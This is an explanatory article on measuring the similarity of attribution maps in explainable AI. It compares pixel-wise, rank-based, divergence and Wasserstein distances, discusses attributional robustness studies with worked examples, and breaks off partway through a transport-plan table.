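# Measuring the similarity of explanation maps: pixel-wise, Wasserstein and transformation-invariant distances

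## What is an attribution map, and why compare two of them?

An attribution map is a set of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. In an image the parts are usually pixels; in other data they may be words, columns of a table or nodes of a graph. Researchers often draw the scores as colours over the image and call the result a heatmap, saliency map or relevance map. Such maps are a standard tool of explainable AI, the field that tries to find out why a neural network gave a particular output.

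Many questions in that field require comparing two maps, such as whether two explanation methods agree, whether an explanation stays stable when the input barely changes, and whether two models, or a model and a person, use the same evidence. Researchers answer these questions by reducing the pair of maps to a single number, and the formula they choose can change the answer. Some formulas compare only the two scores at each pixel. Others account for distance in the image, so that a bright patch five pixels from its counterpart counts as a small difference, and a few ignore position.

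*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents its method using a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. An image classifier gives the photograph a score for each class. The map for "tiger cat" covers the cat, while the map for "boxer", from the same network and photograph, covers the dog. Each map therefore belongs to one output, so an image has no single map. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an attribution method as a function that takes a classifier, an image and a class, and returns a signed score for every location.

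### Four ways to make a map

Gradient saliency, the method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), scores each pixel by how fast the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. This can fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets a score of zero, even though the output rose from 0 to 1 only because *x* rose from 0 to 2.

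Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how much that pixel changed. In the example, *x* now gets a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

Grad-CAM takes the many small grids of activations in the network's last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score, adds them together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. At each layer, LRP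 splits each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, keeping the total constant, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels.

The resulting maps differ in what their values mean and in their resolution. Integrated Gradients and LRP give positive scores to evidence for the class and negative scores to evidence against it. Grad-CAM discards the negative scores, and Simonyan's saliency keeps only the size of each gradient. In the experiments of Stefani and colleagues, the images measured 448 by 448 pixels and the Grad-CAM grid 14 by 14, so each cell covered a square 32 pixels wide. Gradient saliency has a value for every pixel, but raw gradients are noisy, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, and researchers often average the maps of many nearby inputs to reduce the noise. The same cat can appear as a smooth blob under Grad-CAM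 and as scattered speckles under gradient saliency.

### "What the model attends to"

When people say that a model attends to the cat's ears, they mean that a particular attribution method, run on that model, gave the ears high scores. Those scores may not reflect what the model relies on.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested how far attribution maps show what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark covered 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version, half of each in another, and none in the third. Networks trained on the uneven version learned to use the watermark: the chance that they ranked a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer went with the class. Yet the watermark stood out in the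 maps for all the networks, under all five attribution methods, rather than mainly for those that had learned to use it. Whether the test image carried the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of the marked area, while the training condition explained at most 3%.

The maps are not quite wrong, because networks trained without watermarks ranked images somewhat worse when the marks were unevenly spread over the test set (0.85 against 0.90), so the mark probably did affect their outputs. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values before comparing the maps, which removes the direction of the effect. But if maps highlight an unfamiliar mark as strongly as a learned shortcut, a map alone cannot show that the model relies on the shortcut.

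The shorthand is especially confusing with transformers, because these networks have attention weights. An attention weight sets how much of one token (a word piece or an image patch) flows into the updated version of another within a single layer. It stays the same whichever output one wants to explain, so a token can have a high attention weight without a high attribution score, or the reverse. Residual connections also carry content around the attention step, and Stefani and colleagues call a plain display of attention weights unfaithful because it omits these connections. Their own transformer maps combine the weights with gradients of the class score.

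### What each comparison is for

Researchers who run two attribution methods on one model usually want to know whether to trust the methods. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) keeps an online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, which lists a good deal of work that treats agreement between methods as a sign that they have converged on a reliable explanation. The catalogue also cites a 2020 warning by Kumar and colleagues that methods may share biases, so they can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either method is wrong. For the levelled-off function above, gradient saliency gives 0 and Integrated Gradients gives 1, and each is correct about the quantity it computes.

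Comparing maps from two models, with the image and the attribution method held fixed, is meant to show whether the models use the same evidence. *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps* (2024), for example, correlates the heatmaps of two networks, one trained on the image collection ImageNet and the other on Ecoset. But Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP can assign different scores to two networks that give identical outputs for every possible input, so maps can differ even when the networks compute the same function. If each architecture needs its own attribution method, the comparison also varies the method along with the model. It is also unclear whether maps should agree across models. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, notes that different architectures may learn distinct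 and equally valid rationales.

Comparing the maps for one input before and after a small change tests whether the explanation is stable. This matters because people tend to assume that the explanation of one case also applies to a case that looks the same. Subhash and colleagues collect formulas for checking this, such as the largest change in the map over all inputs within a given radius. They distinguish the sensitivity of the explanation from the sensitivity of the model. If the model's output changes sharply, a faithful map may have to change sharply too, so an unstable map counts against the explanation method only where the output is stable.

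The last comparison is between a map and something outside the model. When that is a known answer, the aim is to show that the method is correct. This is the most popular test, and Dembinsky and colleagues count 119 references for it. A simple version is the pointing game, which scores a hit when the highest point of the map falls inside the object that a human annotator marked. But the annotator marks where the object is, and the network may have used something else. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a cabbage butterfly whose map also covered the leaf, which may well have contributed to the prediction. When a map misses the object, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the model or the attribution method.

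With eye-tracking data, the intended conclusion is instead that a model and a person use the same parts of the image. Stefani and colleagues used recordings from 25 people classifying birds and from one radiologist reading chest X-rays. The networks were not trained on the gaze data, so any match came from learning the labels. Stefani and colleagues explicitly decline to call a model better for resembling people.

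### Distance, invariance and equivariance

A similarity measure gives a higher number the more alike two maps are, while a distance gives a lower one, reaching zero for maps it treats as the same. In mathematics, a *metric* is a distance that is zero only for identical maps, is the same in both directions, and is never greater between two maps than the sum of their distances to a third. Subtracting a similarity from one does not guarantee the last rule. For example, one minus the cosine of the angle between two maps breaks it for the two-pixel maps (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The first and last maps are each 0.29 from the middle one, but they are 1 from each other. Papers on explanation often use "metric" for any evaluation score.

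A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying that transformation to only one of the two maps leaves the result unchanged. Writing *d* for the distance, *m* and *m*′ for the maps and *T* for the transformation, this means *d*(*Tm*, *m*′) = *d*(*m*, *m*′). Sliding both maps together doesn't test invariance, because they stay aligned. An invariant distance is zero between a map and its transformed copy, so it is strictly a metric between families of maps that differ by the transformation, not between individual maps.

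A distance can be designed to be invariant to some transformations and not others. The one in *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) is invariant to shifts but not to changes in orientation, which suited the paper's task of retrieving thunderstorms of similar shape and direction wherever they occurred.

An attribution method is *equivariant* to a transformation if transforming the input transforms the map in the same way. For example, mirroring a photograph would mirror its map. Real methods are only partly equivariant. A Grad-CAM grid with cells 32 pixels wide generally cannot follow a five-pixel shift of the image exactly. If someone shifts an image and then compares the maps with a shift-invariant distance, any remaining difference may come from the model or from the method's imperfect equivariance.

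### Two meanings of "scale"

Some transformations change the scores but leave the pixels in place, such as multiplying all scores by a positive constant, adding a constant or flipping the sign. Others move the pattern within the image by shifting, resizing or rotating it. Papers use "scale" for both multiplying the scores and resizing the pattern, so a claim of "scale invariance" is ambiguous unless the meaning is specified. A strip of eight pixels shows the difference.

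| | Scores | Scores divided by their total |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 1 3 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 .2 .6 .2 0 0 0 0 |
| Value scaling by 2 | 0 2 6 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 .2 .6 .2 0 0 0 0 |
| Spatial scaling by 2 | 0 0 1 1 3 3 1 1 | 0 0 .1 .1 .3 .3 .1 .1 |

Dividing a map's scores by their total undoes value scaling but not spatial scaling. Similarity measures also differ in whether they handle changes in value or changes in position. Stefani and colleagues prove that Pearson correlation stays the same after multiplying one map's scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them, but it can change when the map is shifted. *Fast rigid alignment of heterogeneous images in sliced Wasserstein distance* (2025) reports experiments that shifted an image relative to its copy. Wasserstein distances grew in proportion to the shift, while the ordinary Euclidean distance did not.

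### What happens to the maps first

Researchers rarely compare raw maps. Score ranges differ between methods, so researchers convert the scores to a common form, and each step of the conversion introduces an invariance or discards information before they apply any similarity measure.

In a colour image, each pixel gets three scores, one per channel, which can be combined into one in several ways. Suppose the scores are +3, −3 and 0. Adding them gives 0, so the pixel vanishes from the map, while adding their absolute values gives 6. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, which is 3, and Clark and colleagues average the absolute values, which gives 2. For Integrated Gradients and LRP, the signed sum preserves the total, but like the other options it affects which pixels stand out.

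Taking absolute values also makes a map indistinguishable from its negative, so evidence for a class looks the same as evidence against it. Setting negative scores to zero instead keeps only the evidence in favour. Stefani and colleagues do this because gaze recordings have no negative values to compare with. Some researchers keep both signs. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, LRP maps of tissue run from −1 to 1, with red marking evidence for the class and blue marking evidence against it.

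Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest score and divides by the range, so that every map runs from 0 to 1. This removes the effects of multiplying the scores by a positive factor or adding a constant to them. It can also exaggerate small differences, since the almost flat scores 100, 101, 102 become 0, 0.5, 1, just as 0, 50, 100 do. Conversely, a single extremely high score squeezes all the others towards zero.

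Normalising the map to a total of one turns it into a distribution of mass over the image, but discards the original total. With Integrated Gradients, that total is how much higher the model's output is for the image than for the baseline, so predictions that rose by 0.9 and 0.3 can end up with the same map.

The order of the steps also matters. Stefani and colleagues resize the map to the image, set negatives to zero, apply min-max scaling and then divide by the total. Three pixels with scores −1, 0 and 1 become 0, 0 and 1. If min-max scaling came before the negatives were removed, they would become 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and a pixel that contributed nothing would hold a third of the mass. The standard Wasserstein distance requires non-negative scores and equal totals, so using it on signed maps means making some of these choices.

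## What do pixel-by-pixel measures compute, and why do they mislead?

The simplest way to compare two maps with the same size and range of scores is to measure how far their scores differ at each pixel and combine these differences over the whole image. Most of the measures that researchers apply to attribution maps do this. They differ in which changes to the scores affect the result, but none of them takes into account how far apart pixels are in the image, which causes most of their misleading results.

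Below, *a* and *b* are the two maps, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are their scores at pixel *i*, and Σ means a sum over all pixels. The example is a strip of four pixels with *a* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and *b* = (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1). The highest score is at the first pixel in *a* and at the second in *b*, and the fourth pixel has a nonzero score only in *b*.

### Differences, angles and correlations

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences. The L2 distance, or Euclidean distance, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

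L1 = Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² )

In the example, L1 is 0.4 and L2 is 0.24. Squaring makes L2 larger for one large difference than for several small ones with the same sum. Both distances depend on the size of the scores, so doubling every score in one map changes the distances even though the map's pattern stays the same.

Cosine similarity removes that dependence. It is the cosine of the angle between the two maps when each is written as a vector with one entry per pixel.

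cosine = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / ( √Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ² )

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If neither map has negative scores, the result is 0 when no pixel has a positive score in both maps. The example gives 0.92.

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each map's average score from that map. It is high when the pixels above average in one map are also above average in the other. In the example, it is 0.74. The subtraction can change the result a lot. The two-pixel maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0 and a Pearson correlation of −1. Adding 10 to every score raises the cosine to 0.995 but leaves the Pearson correlation at −1.

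Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) encountered this problem in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* when they measured how much rotating an image by 90 degrees changed a network's feature maps. Across layers, the cosine scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the average size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for the Pearson scores. Although they compared feature maps rather than attributions, the same arithmetic applies to any map whose values are well above zero.

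These measures are closely related. For maps scaled to length 1, the squared L2 distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity). Likewise, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) point out in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* that Pearson correlation amounts to an L2 distance between maps with a mean of zero and a variance of one.

### Ranks and top pixels

Spearman correlation discards the scores and keeps only their order. One ranks the pixels of each map and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

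Spearman = 1 − 6 Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R*′ᵢ)² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

where *R*ᵢ and *R*′ᵢ are the ranks of pixel *i* in the two maps and *n* is the number of pixels. In the example only the first two pixels swap places, which gives 0.8. Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of pixels instead. It is the share of pairs that both maps put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Five of the six pairs agree in the example, so the result is 0.67. Wang and Kong, in a 2022 paper on protecting attributions against attack, showed that the expected Kendall correlation rises with cosine similarity, so switching between the two does not give a fully independent check.

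Often only the most important pixels are of interest, so some measures compare just the *k* highest-scoring pixels in each map. Top-*k* intersection is the share of these *k* pixels that the two maps have in common. Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared pixels by the number that appear in either set.

top-*k* intersection = |*S* ∩ *T*| / *k*

intersection over union = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S* ∪ *T*|

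When half of the top pixels match, the first measure gives 0.5 and the second 0.33. Intersection over union can also compare other regions, such as all pixels above a threshold. Both measures depend heavily on the cutoff. In the four-pixel example, both are 0 for *k* = 1 and 1 for *k* = 2.

On images, rank measures are sensitive to tiny fluctuations in the scores of unimportant pixels. A map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores, most of them typically close to zero, so small changes reorder them. Spearman correlation gives a swap between two negligible pixels as much weight as a swap at the top of the ranking. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) shows the effect of crowding on synthetic data by adding more and more features while keeping their true importances between 0 and 0.4. As the estimated scores began to overlap, the number of reliably ranked positions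 fell steadily.

### Maps as distributions

If the scores in each map are non-negative and add up to one, both maps are distributions of mass over the image. Histogram intersection adds up the mass they share at each pixel.

histogram intersection = Σ min(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)

In the example it is 0.8. Kümmerer and colleagues show that it always equals 1 minus half the L1 distance.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence treats one map as a prediction of the other and measures how much information the prediction loses.

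KL(*b* ‖ *a*) = Σ *b*ᵢ log(*b*ᵢ / *a*ᵢ)

KL divergence is not symmetric. With *b* as the target in the example, the divergence is infinite, because *a* has nothing at the fourth pixel, where *b* has 0.1. With *a* as the target, it is only 0.24 (using base-2 logarithms). In practice, researchers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, but empty pixels still dominate the result. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) tested this in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, using gaze maps, which record where people look in a photograph. They set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero and compared the damaged map with the original. Pearson correlation fell from 1 to 0.85 and histogram intersection from 1 to 0.78. KL divergence rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 for a completely uniform map.

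The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each map with the average of the two, *c* = (*a* + *b*)/2.

JS = ½ KL(*a* ‖ *c*) + ½ KL(*b* ‖ *c*)

It is symmetric and, with base-2 logarithms, ranges from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps that share no mass. In the example, it is 0.07.

Depending on the formula, the same pair of four-pixel maps gets a perfect score, a score of zero or an infinite distance. Researchers also can't avoid choosing a formula by finding one map that does well under all of them. Kümmerer and colleagues simulated eye fixations from a distribution they had chosen, so they knew the right answer exactly. Even then, they needed five differently shaped maps to get the best score on all seven measures they tried.

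### Which changes to the scores have no effect

The table shows what happens when only one map's scores change. "Same" means the result never changes, and "varies" means it can.

| Measure | Multiply by a positive constant | Add a constant | Any strictly increasing transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 | varies | varies | varies |
| Cosine | same | varies | varies |
| Pearson | same | same | varies |
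| Spearman, Kendall | same | same | same |
| Top-*k* intersection, intersection over union of top-*k* sets | same | same | same |
| Intersection over union above a fixed threshold | varies | varies | varies |
| Histogram intersection, KL and Jensen-Shannon, after dividing each map by its total | same | varies | varies |

Squaring the scores of a non-negative map, for instance, sharpens its peaks but keeps the pixels in the same order. The example map *a* and its square therefore have a Spearman correlation of 1, while their Pearson correlation is 0.95. Comparing only ranks is useful when two attribution methods put their scores on unrelated scales. It loses information when the sizes of the scores matter, since a map with one dominant pixel and a map that declines gently can have the same ranks.

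Preparing the maps differently can remove an invariance listed in the table or add another. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) computes its rank correlations on absolute scores. Adding a constant to the signed scores can then change the correlation. For example, −3 ranks above 2 in absolute value, but adding 3 to both gives 0 and 5, which reverses their order. Flipping the sign of every score has no effect.

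### Shuffling the pixels

Shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way doesn't change the result of any measure above. Each score in *a* is still paired with the same score in *b*, and every formula is a sum over such pairs, a count of shared pixels, or a calculation on ranks, means and totals, none of which depends on the order of the pixels. Two smooth blobs over a cat's head therefore get the same similarity score as the two sets of scattered pixels that shuffling turns them into.

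A measure with this property cannot use information about which pixels are neighbours. Some measures lack the property. SSIM, an index of image quality, compares small windows, and the Wasserstein distance increases with how far mass has to move.

The consequence is easiest to see on a strip of ten pixels. Suppose one map has all its mass at pixel 2, and the other has all its mass at either pixel 3 or pixel 9.

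| Measure | Pixel 2 and pixel 3 | Pixel 2 and pixel 9 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 2 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0 |
| Pearson and Spearman | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Top-1 intersection, intersection over union, histogram intersection | 0 | 0 |
| KL | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the shift | 1 pixel | 7 pixels |

The columns have to match by the shuffling argument, because swapping pixels 3 and 9 in both maps is a joint shuffle that turns the first comparison into the second. No measure in this family can therefore distinguish a near miss from a complete one. Bylinskii and colleagues make the same point about gaze prediction, where a map that shares no pixels with the true one scores zero wherever its mass lies.

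Real maps are smoother than single spikes, which makes the problem less severe. Suppose the mass spreads over three pixels as 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. Shifting this bump by one pixel gives a histogram intersection of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.67. A shift of two pixels gives 0.25 and 0.17, and from three pixels on, both are zero. So pixel-wise measures do reflect distance as long as the bumps overlap, and wider bumps still overlap at larger shifts. Blurry maps therefore lose less similarity than fine-grained ones when they shift by the same amount.

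### When unrelated maps look alike

Pixel-wise measures also make the opposite error. Maps with nothing important in common can score as similar because they share a large empty background or tend to concentrate mass in the middle.

The background problem appears in *Challenging the Black Box* (Nieradzik, Sieburg-Rockel et al., 2024), which compared attribution methods on a network that identifies wood species from microscope images. The paper used Pearson correlation and a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The variant treats each pixel's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability that the pixel is important, computes a divergence at every pixel and averages over the image. Averaged over all pairs of methods, the Pearson correlation was 0.17, which is weak, but the divergence was 0.05 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (maximum), which looks like close agreement.

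A small calculation suggests how both numbers can hold. Take two maps of 1,000 pixels, each with a score of 1 at 25 pixels and 0 elsewhere, with no overlap between the two sets of 25. The 50 pixels where the maps differ each contribute 1 and the other 950 contribute nothing, so the average is 0.05. Two maps with no important pixels in common can therefore get the same figure as the wood maps. Nieradzik and colleagues read both numbers as weak agreement, but someone who saw only the divergence could easily have concluded that agreement was strong. Plain gradients came closest to the regions that wood anatomists had marked according to Pearson, but Grad-CAM came closest according to the divergence.

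Shared central bias is best documented for gaze maps. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and viewers tend to look there anyway. Bylinskii and colleagues scored four simple predictions of where people would look against recordings of 39 people looking at 300 photographs.

| Prediction | Histogram intersection | Pearson | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze of one real observer of the same photograph | 0.38 | 0.53 | 6.19 |
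| A fixed blob in the centre | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Gaze map of a different photograph | 0.34 | 0.20 | 6.12 |
| A uniform map | 0.33 | 0.00 | 2.09 |

Histogram intersection ranks a blob that ignores the photograph above the gaze map of a person who looked at it. KL divergence does the same, and also ranks the uniform map above the person's, because one observer's gaze leaves many pixels empty. Pearson correlation ranks these maps correctly, but it gives 0.20 to the gaze map of an unrelated photograph. Attribution maps for photographs with centred subjects probably share some of this bias towards the centre. If so, a modest positive correlation between two maps is weak evidence that they agree about anything specific to that image.

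The attribution method can also add common structure to the maps. LIME, for example, divides an image into patches of similar colour and then scores each patch as a whole. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods respond to their settings, reran LIME with different random seeds and found high similarity between the maps when comparing the directions of their edges. The proposed explanation is that the patches give all the maps the same outlines, whatever the scores inside them.

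### Small shifts and the robustness of explanations

Attributional robustness is the stability of an explanation under imperceptible changes to the input. In 2019 Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed how to construct tiny perturbations that greatly alter the attribution map but leave the predicted class unchanged. They and the researchers who later proposed defences measured the change in the maps with top-*k* intersection, Spearman rank correlation or Kendall rank correlation. By these measures the maps looked very fragile.

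Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that much of this fragility comes from the measures. In their examples from flower photographs, the top-*k* intersection between the maps before and after an attack was as low as 0.04, although the highlighted pixels stayed on the flower. Random noise could lower these scores as much as a deliberate attack. For Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits, random noise alone lowered the rank correlation between the original and new maps to 0.53 (Spearman) and 0.43 (Kendall).

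Their remedy, LENS (for "locality-sensitive"), counts near misses as matches. It draws a square window around each top pixel, reaching *w* pixels in every direction, so *w* = 1 gives a 3 by 3 window. They call the share of the original top pixels that fall inside the windows around the new ones precision, and the share of the new top pixels that fall inside the windows around the original ones recall. Both reduce to top-*k* intersection when *w* = 0. For Spearman and Kendall, LENS replaces each pixel's score with the average over its window before ranking the pixels.

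A second change addresses top pixels that crowd into one small area. After choosing the highest-scoring pixel, the algorithm excludes its neighbours, picks the highest of the rest, and repeats this until it has *k* spread-out pixels. The scores below are for one flower photograph before and after an attack, with *k* = 1,000.

| | Top pixels: recall | Top pixels: precision | Spread-out pixels: recall | Spread-out pixels: precision |
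|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 3-by-3 window | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 5-by-5 window | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The same pattern held on average. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, two collections of small images, top-*k* intersection after the attack was near 0.4, while precision with the 3-by-3 window was above 0.9. On the much larger ImageNet, with random noise, Integrated Gradients maps had an average top-*k* intersection of 0.26. A 7-by-7 window raised this to 0.71, and spreading out the pixels raised it to 0.84.

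The new measure could also reverse a comparison between training methods. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small perturbations, seemed to make Integrated Gradients maps on ImageNet less stable when measured by top-*k* intersection (0.19 against 0.26 for ordinary training), but slightly more stable when measured with the 7-by-7 window (0.73 against 0.71).

We can conclude very little from the rise in scores. Kamath and colleagues prove that the distance behind LENS can only stay the same or fall as the window grows, whether or not the maps are related. Chance agreement also rises with window size. In a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, two random sets of 1,000 pixels share about 2% of their members. But 7-by-7 windows around 1,000 scattered pixels cover roughly 60% of the image, so the locality-aware score of the two random sets would be about 0.6. The top pixels in real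 maps cluster, which lowers this figure, whereas spreading them out on purpose raises it. An average of 0.71 is hard to interpret without knowing the score that maps of unrelated photographs would get.

Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, showing them a flower photograph with its original and perturbed maps, unlabelled. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with LENS and 30% with top-*k* intersection. But they counted an answer for top-*k* only if the participant preferred the original map. They credited LENS with every answer that the maps were the same, that they differed but both related to the image, or that the perturbed map was better. A participant who saw a clear difference could therefore be counted as agreeing with LENS, the measure by which the maps differ little. The survey suggests that the attacks often left maps that people could still relate to the image, but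 it doesn't establish that LENS matches human judgement of similarity.

The basic criticism holds despite these doubts, because it follows from the arithmetic of the ten-pixel strip. A top-*k* intersection of 0.14 may describe highlights that moved by two pixels or highlights that moved to another part of the picture, and we can't tell which from the number alone. There is further evidence that the attacks exploit this. When Kamath and colleagues redesigned the attack to reduce the LENS score directly, it became weaker, even as measured by top-*k* intersection, so moving highlights a long way seems to be harder than shifting them slightly.

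### Work since 2024

The older measures are still in use. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), a paper on guaranteeing that a map stays stable, evaluates its maps with top-*k* intersection, Kendall's correlation and cosine similarity. The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) averages SSIM, Spearman correlation and the Jaccard index of the top pixels. It rescales Spearman to a range of 0 to 1 to match the other two components, which gives a random ordering 0.5. That component alone therefore adds about 0.17 to the average score of two unrelated maps.

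The suite fixes one earlier weakness by comparing maps only where the prediction stayed the same. Grad-CAM scores highest. With added noise on ImageNet and the ResNet-50 network, it scores 0.88, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.47 for LIME. Grad-CAM may well be the most stable of the three, but its maps are also coarse, so a slight shift reduces their pixel-wise similarity the least. The composite score doesn't separate these two effects.

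In *Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues accept that the usual measures overreact to random changes, but they argue that the main problem is how similar inputs are defined. The network may treat two images quite differently even if they look alike to a person. When the researchers added faint noise to an image, drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. If a copy is misclassified, a change in its map is not necessarily a fault of the attribution method.

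They therefore call two inputs similar only if both the images and the network's raw scores for the predicted class are close. To find such inputs, they train a small generative network for each image on about 1,500 copies of that image, with a penalty that controls how much the class score may change. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average L2 distance between the map of the original image and the maps of the generated images.

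Kiourti and colleagues tested the new measure on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset they trained one good and one poor network, with accuracies of 84% and 57% on CIFAR-10. An older sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the good network and fourth for the poor one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both networks, which Kiourti and colleagues take as a sign that it reflects the attribution method and not the quality of the model.

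The choice of inputs is an improvement, but the formula still uses L2 to compare the maps. If a generated image moves a stroke of a digit by one pixel and the highlight correctly moves with it, the L2 distance is as large as if the highlight had jumped across the image. L2 also grows with the size of the scores. Unless the methods' scores share a common scale, a method with small scores will tend to look robust for any network, and this alone could keep the ranking of methods constant. The two criticisms complement each other because Kamath and colleagues changed how to compare the maps, while Kiourti and colleagues changed which maps to compare.

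### Where location-by-location comparison is right

Pixel-wise measures have several advantages. They need little computation, since most take only a pass or two over the pixels, while Bylinskii and colleagues describe the earth mover's distance as computationally intensive because it has to optimise over the whole map at once. Several are differentiable, so researchers can build them into training; one defence adds a penalty of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the maps before and after a perturbation. They are also standard, so new results can be compared with older ones. Nieradzik and colleagues chose them because, they argue, attribution maps seldom have a structure complex enough to need adjustments for shifts.

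Some evidence suggests that spatial distance often matters less than the ten-pixel strip implies. When Bylinskii and colleagues ranked models of human gaze by different measures, the ranking by earth mover's distance was close to those by Pearson correlation and histogram intersection. They suggest that the models' mistakes were mostly complete misses, which worsen a model's score under every measure, and expected this to change as models improved. They also describe a crowdsourcing experiment by Li and colleagues in which people picked the gaze map that looked closest to the true one. The people's ranking of models was closest to those by Pearson correlation, histogram intersection and a related measure, and furthest from those by KL and earth mover's distance, so accounting for distance does not necessarily bring a measure closer to what people see.

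These measures work best on data in which each location has a fixed meaning. In a table of loan applicants, income and age may be in adjacent columns, but moving importance from one to the other changes the explanation completely. The order of the columns should not affect the comparison, and these measures ignore it. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses Spearman and Kendall for tables, but SSIM for images because images are spatial. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring features that depend on one another, also compares its feature scores by Kendall's correlation and the Jaccard index of the top *k*.

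Even there, the choice of formula matters. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP, a widely used attribution method that relies on random sampling, on the same models and inputs. In one example, a credit model rejected an applicant with high confidence. The top three reasons in the first run were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. The second run's top three included none of these, and instead listed savings, checking account status and credit history.

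Hwang and colleagues found that L2 can make such explanations look stable while rank-based measures reveal large changes among the top features. For example, if the scores of four features go from (0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09) to (0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12), L2 is only 0.04 and the cosine is 0.98, but Spearman is −1 and the most important feature has become the least important. Whether that change is serious depends on the use. An applicant who reads only the first reason on the list would see a different reason, while an analyst who sees the scores would conclude that all four features matter about equally. The formulas provide no reference point for judging whether a value like 0.04 is large, so Hwang and colleagues compare each disagreement with the disagreement between randomly generated explanations.

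## How does the Wasserstein distance compare two maps?

The Wasserstein distance treats each map as a pile of sand spread over the image and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. Work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it travels, so shifting a highlight by one pixel takes little work and shifting it across the image takes a lot. In computer vision, this measure is usually called the earth mover's distance.

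### Transport plans

A transport plan is a table showing how much mass goes from each pixel of one map to each pixel of the other. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) describes the problem in terms of warehouses and factories. Each warehouse holds some raw material, each factory needs some, and every route has a price per unit. A plan is valid if it empties every warehouse and gives every factory exactly what it needs. For attribution maps, the warehouses are the pixels of the first map, the factories are the pixels of the second, and the distance between two pixels replaces the price.

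Here is a cheapest plan for the four-pixel maps used earlier, *a* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and *b* = (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1).

| | To pixel 1 | To pixel 2 | To pixel 3 | To pixel 4 | Total (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From pixel 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| From pixel 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| From pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
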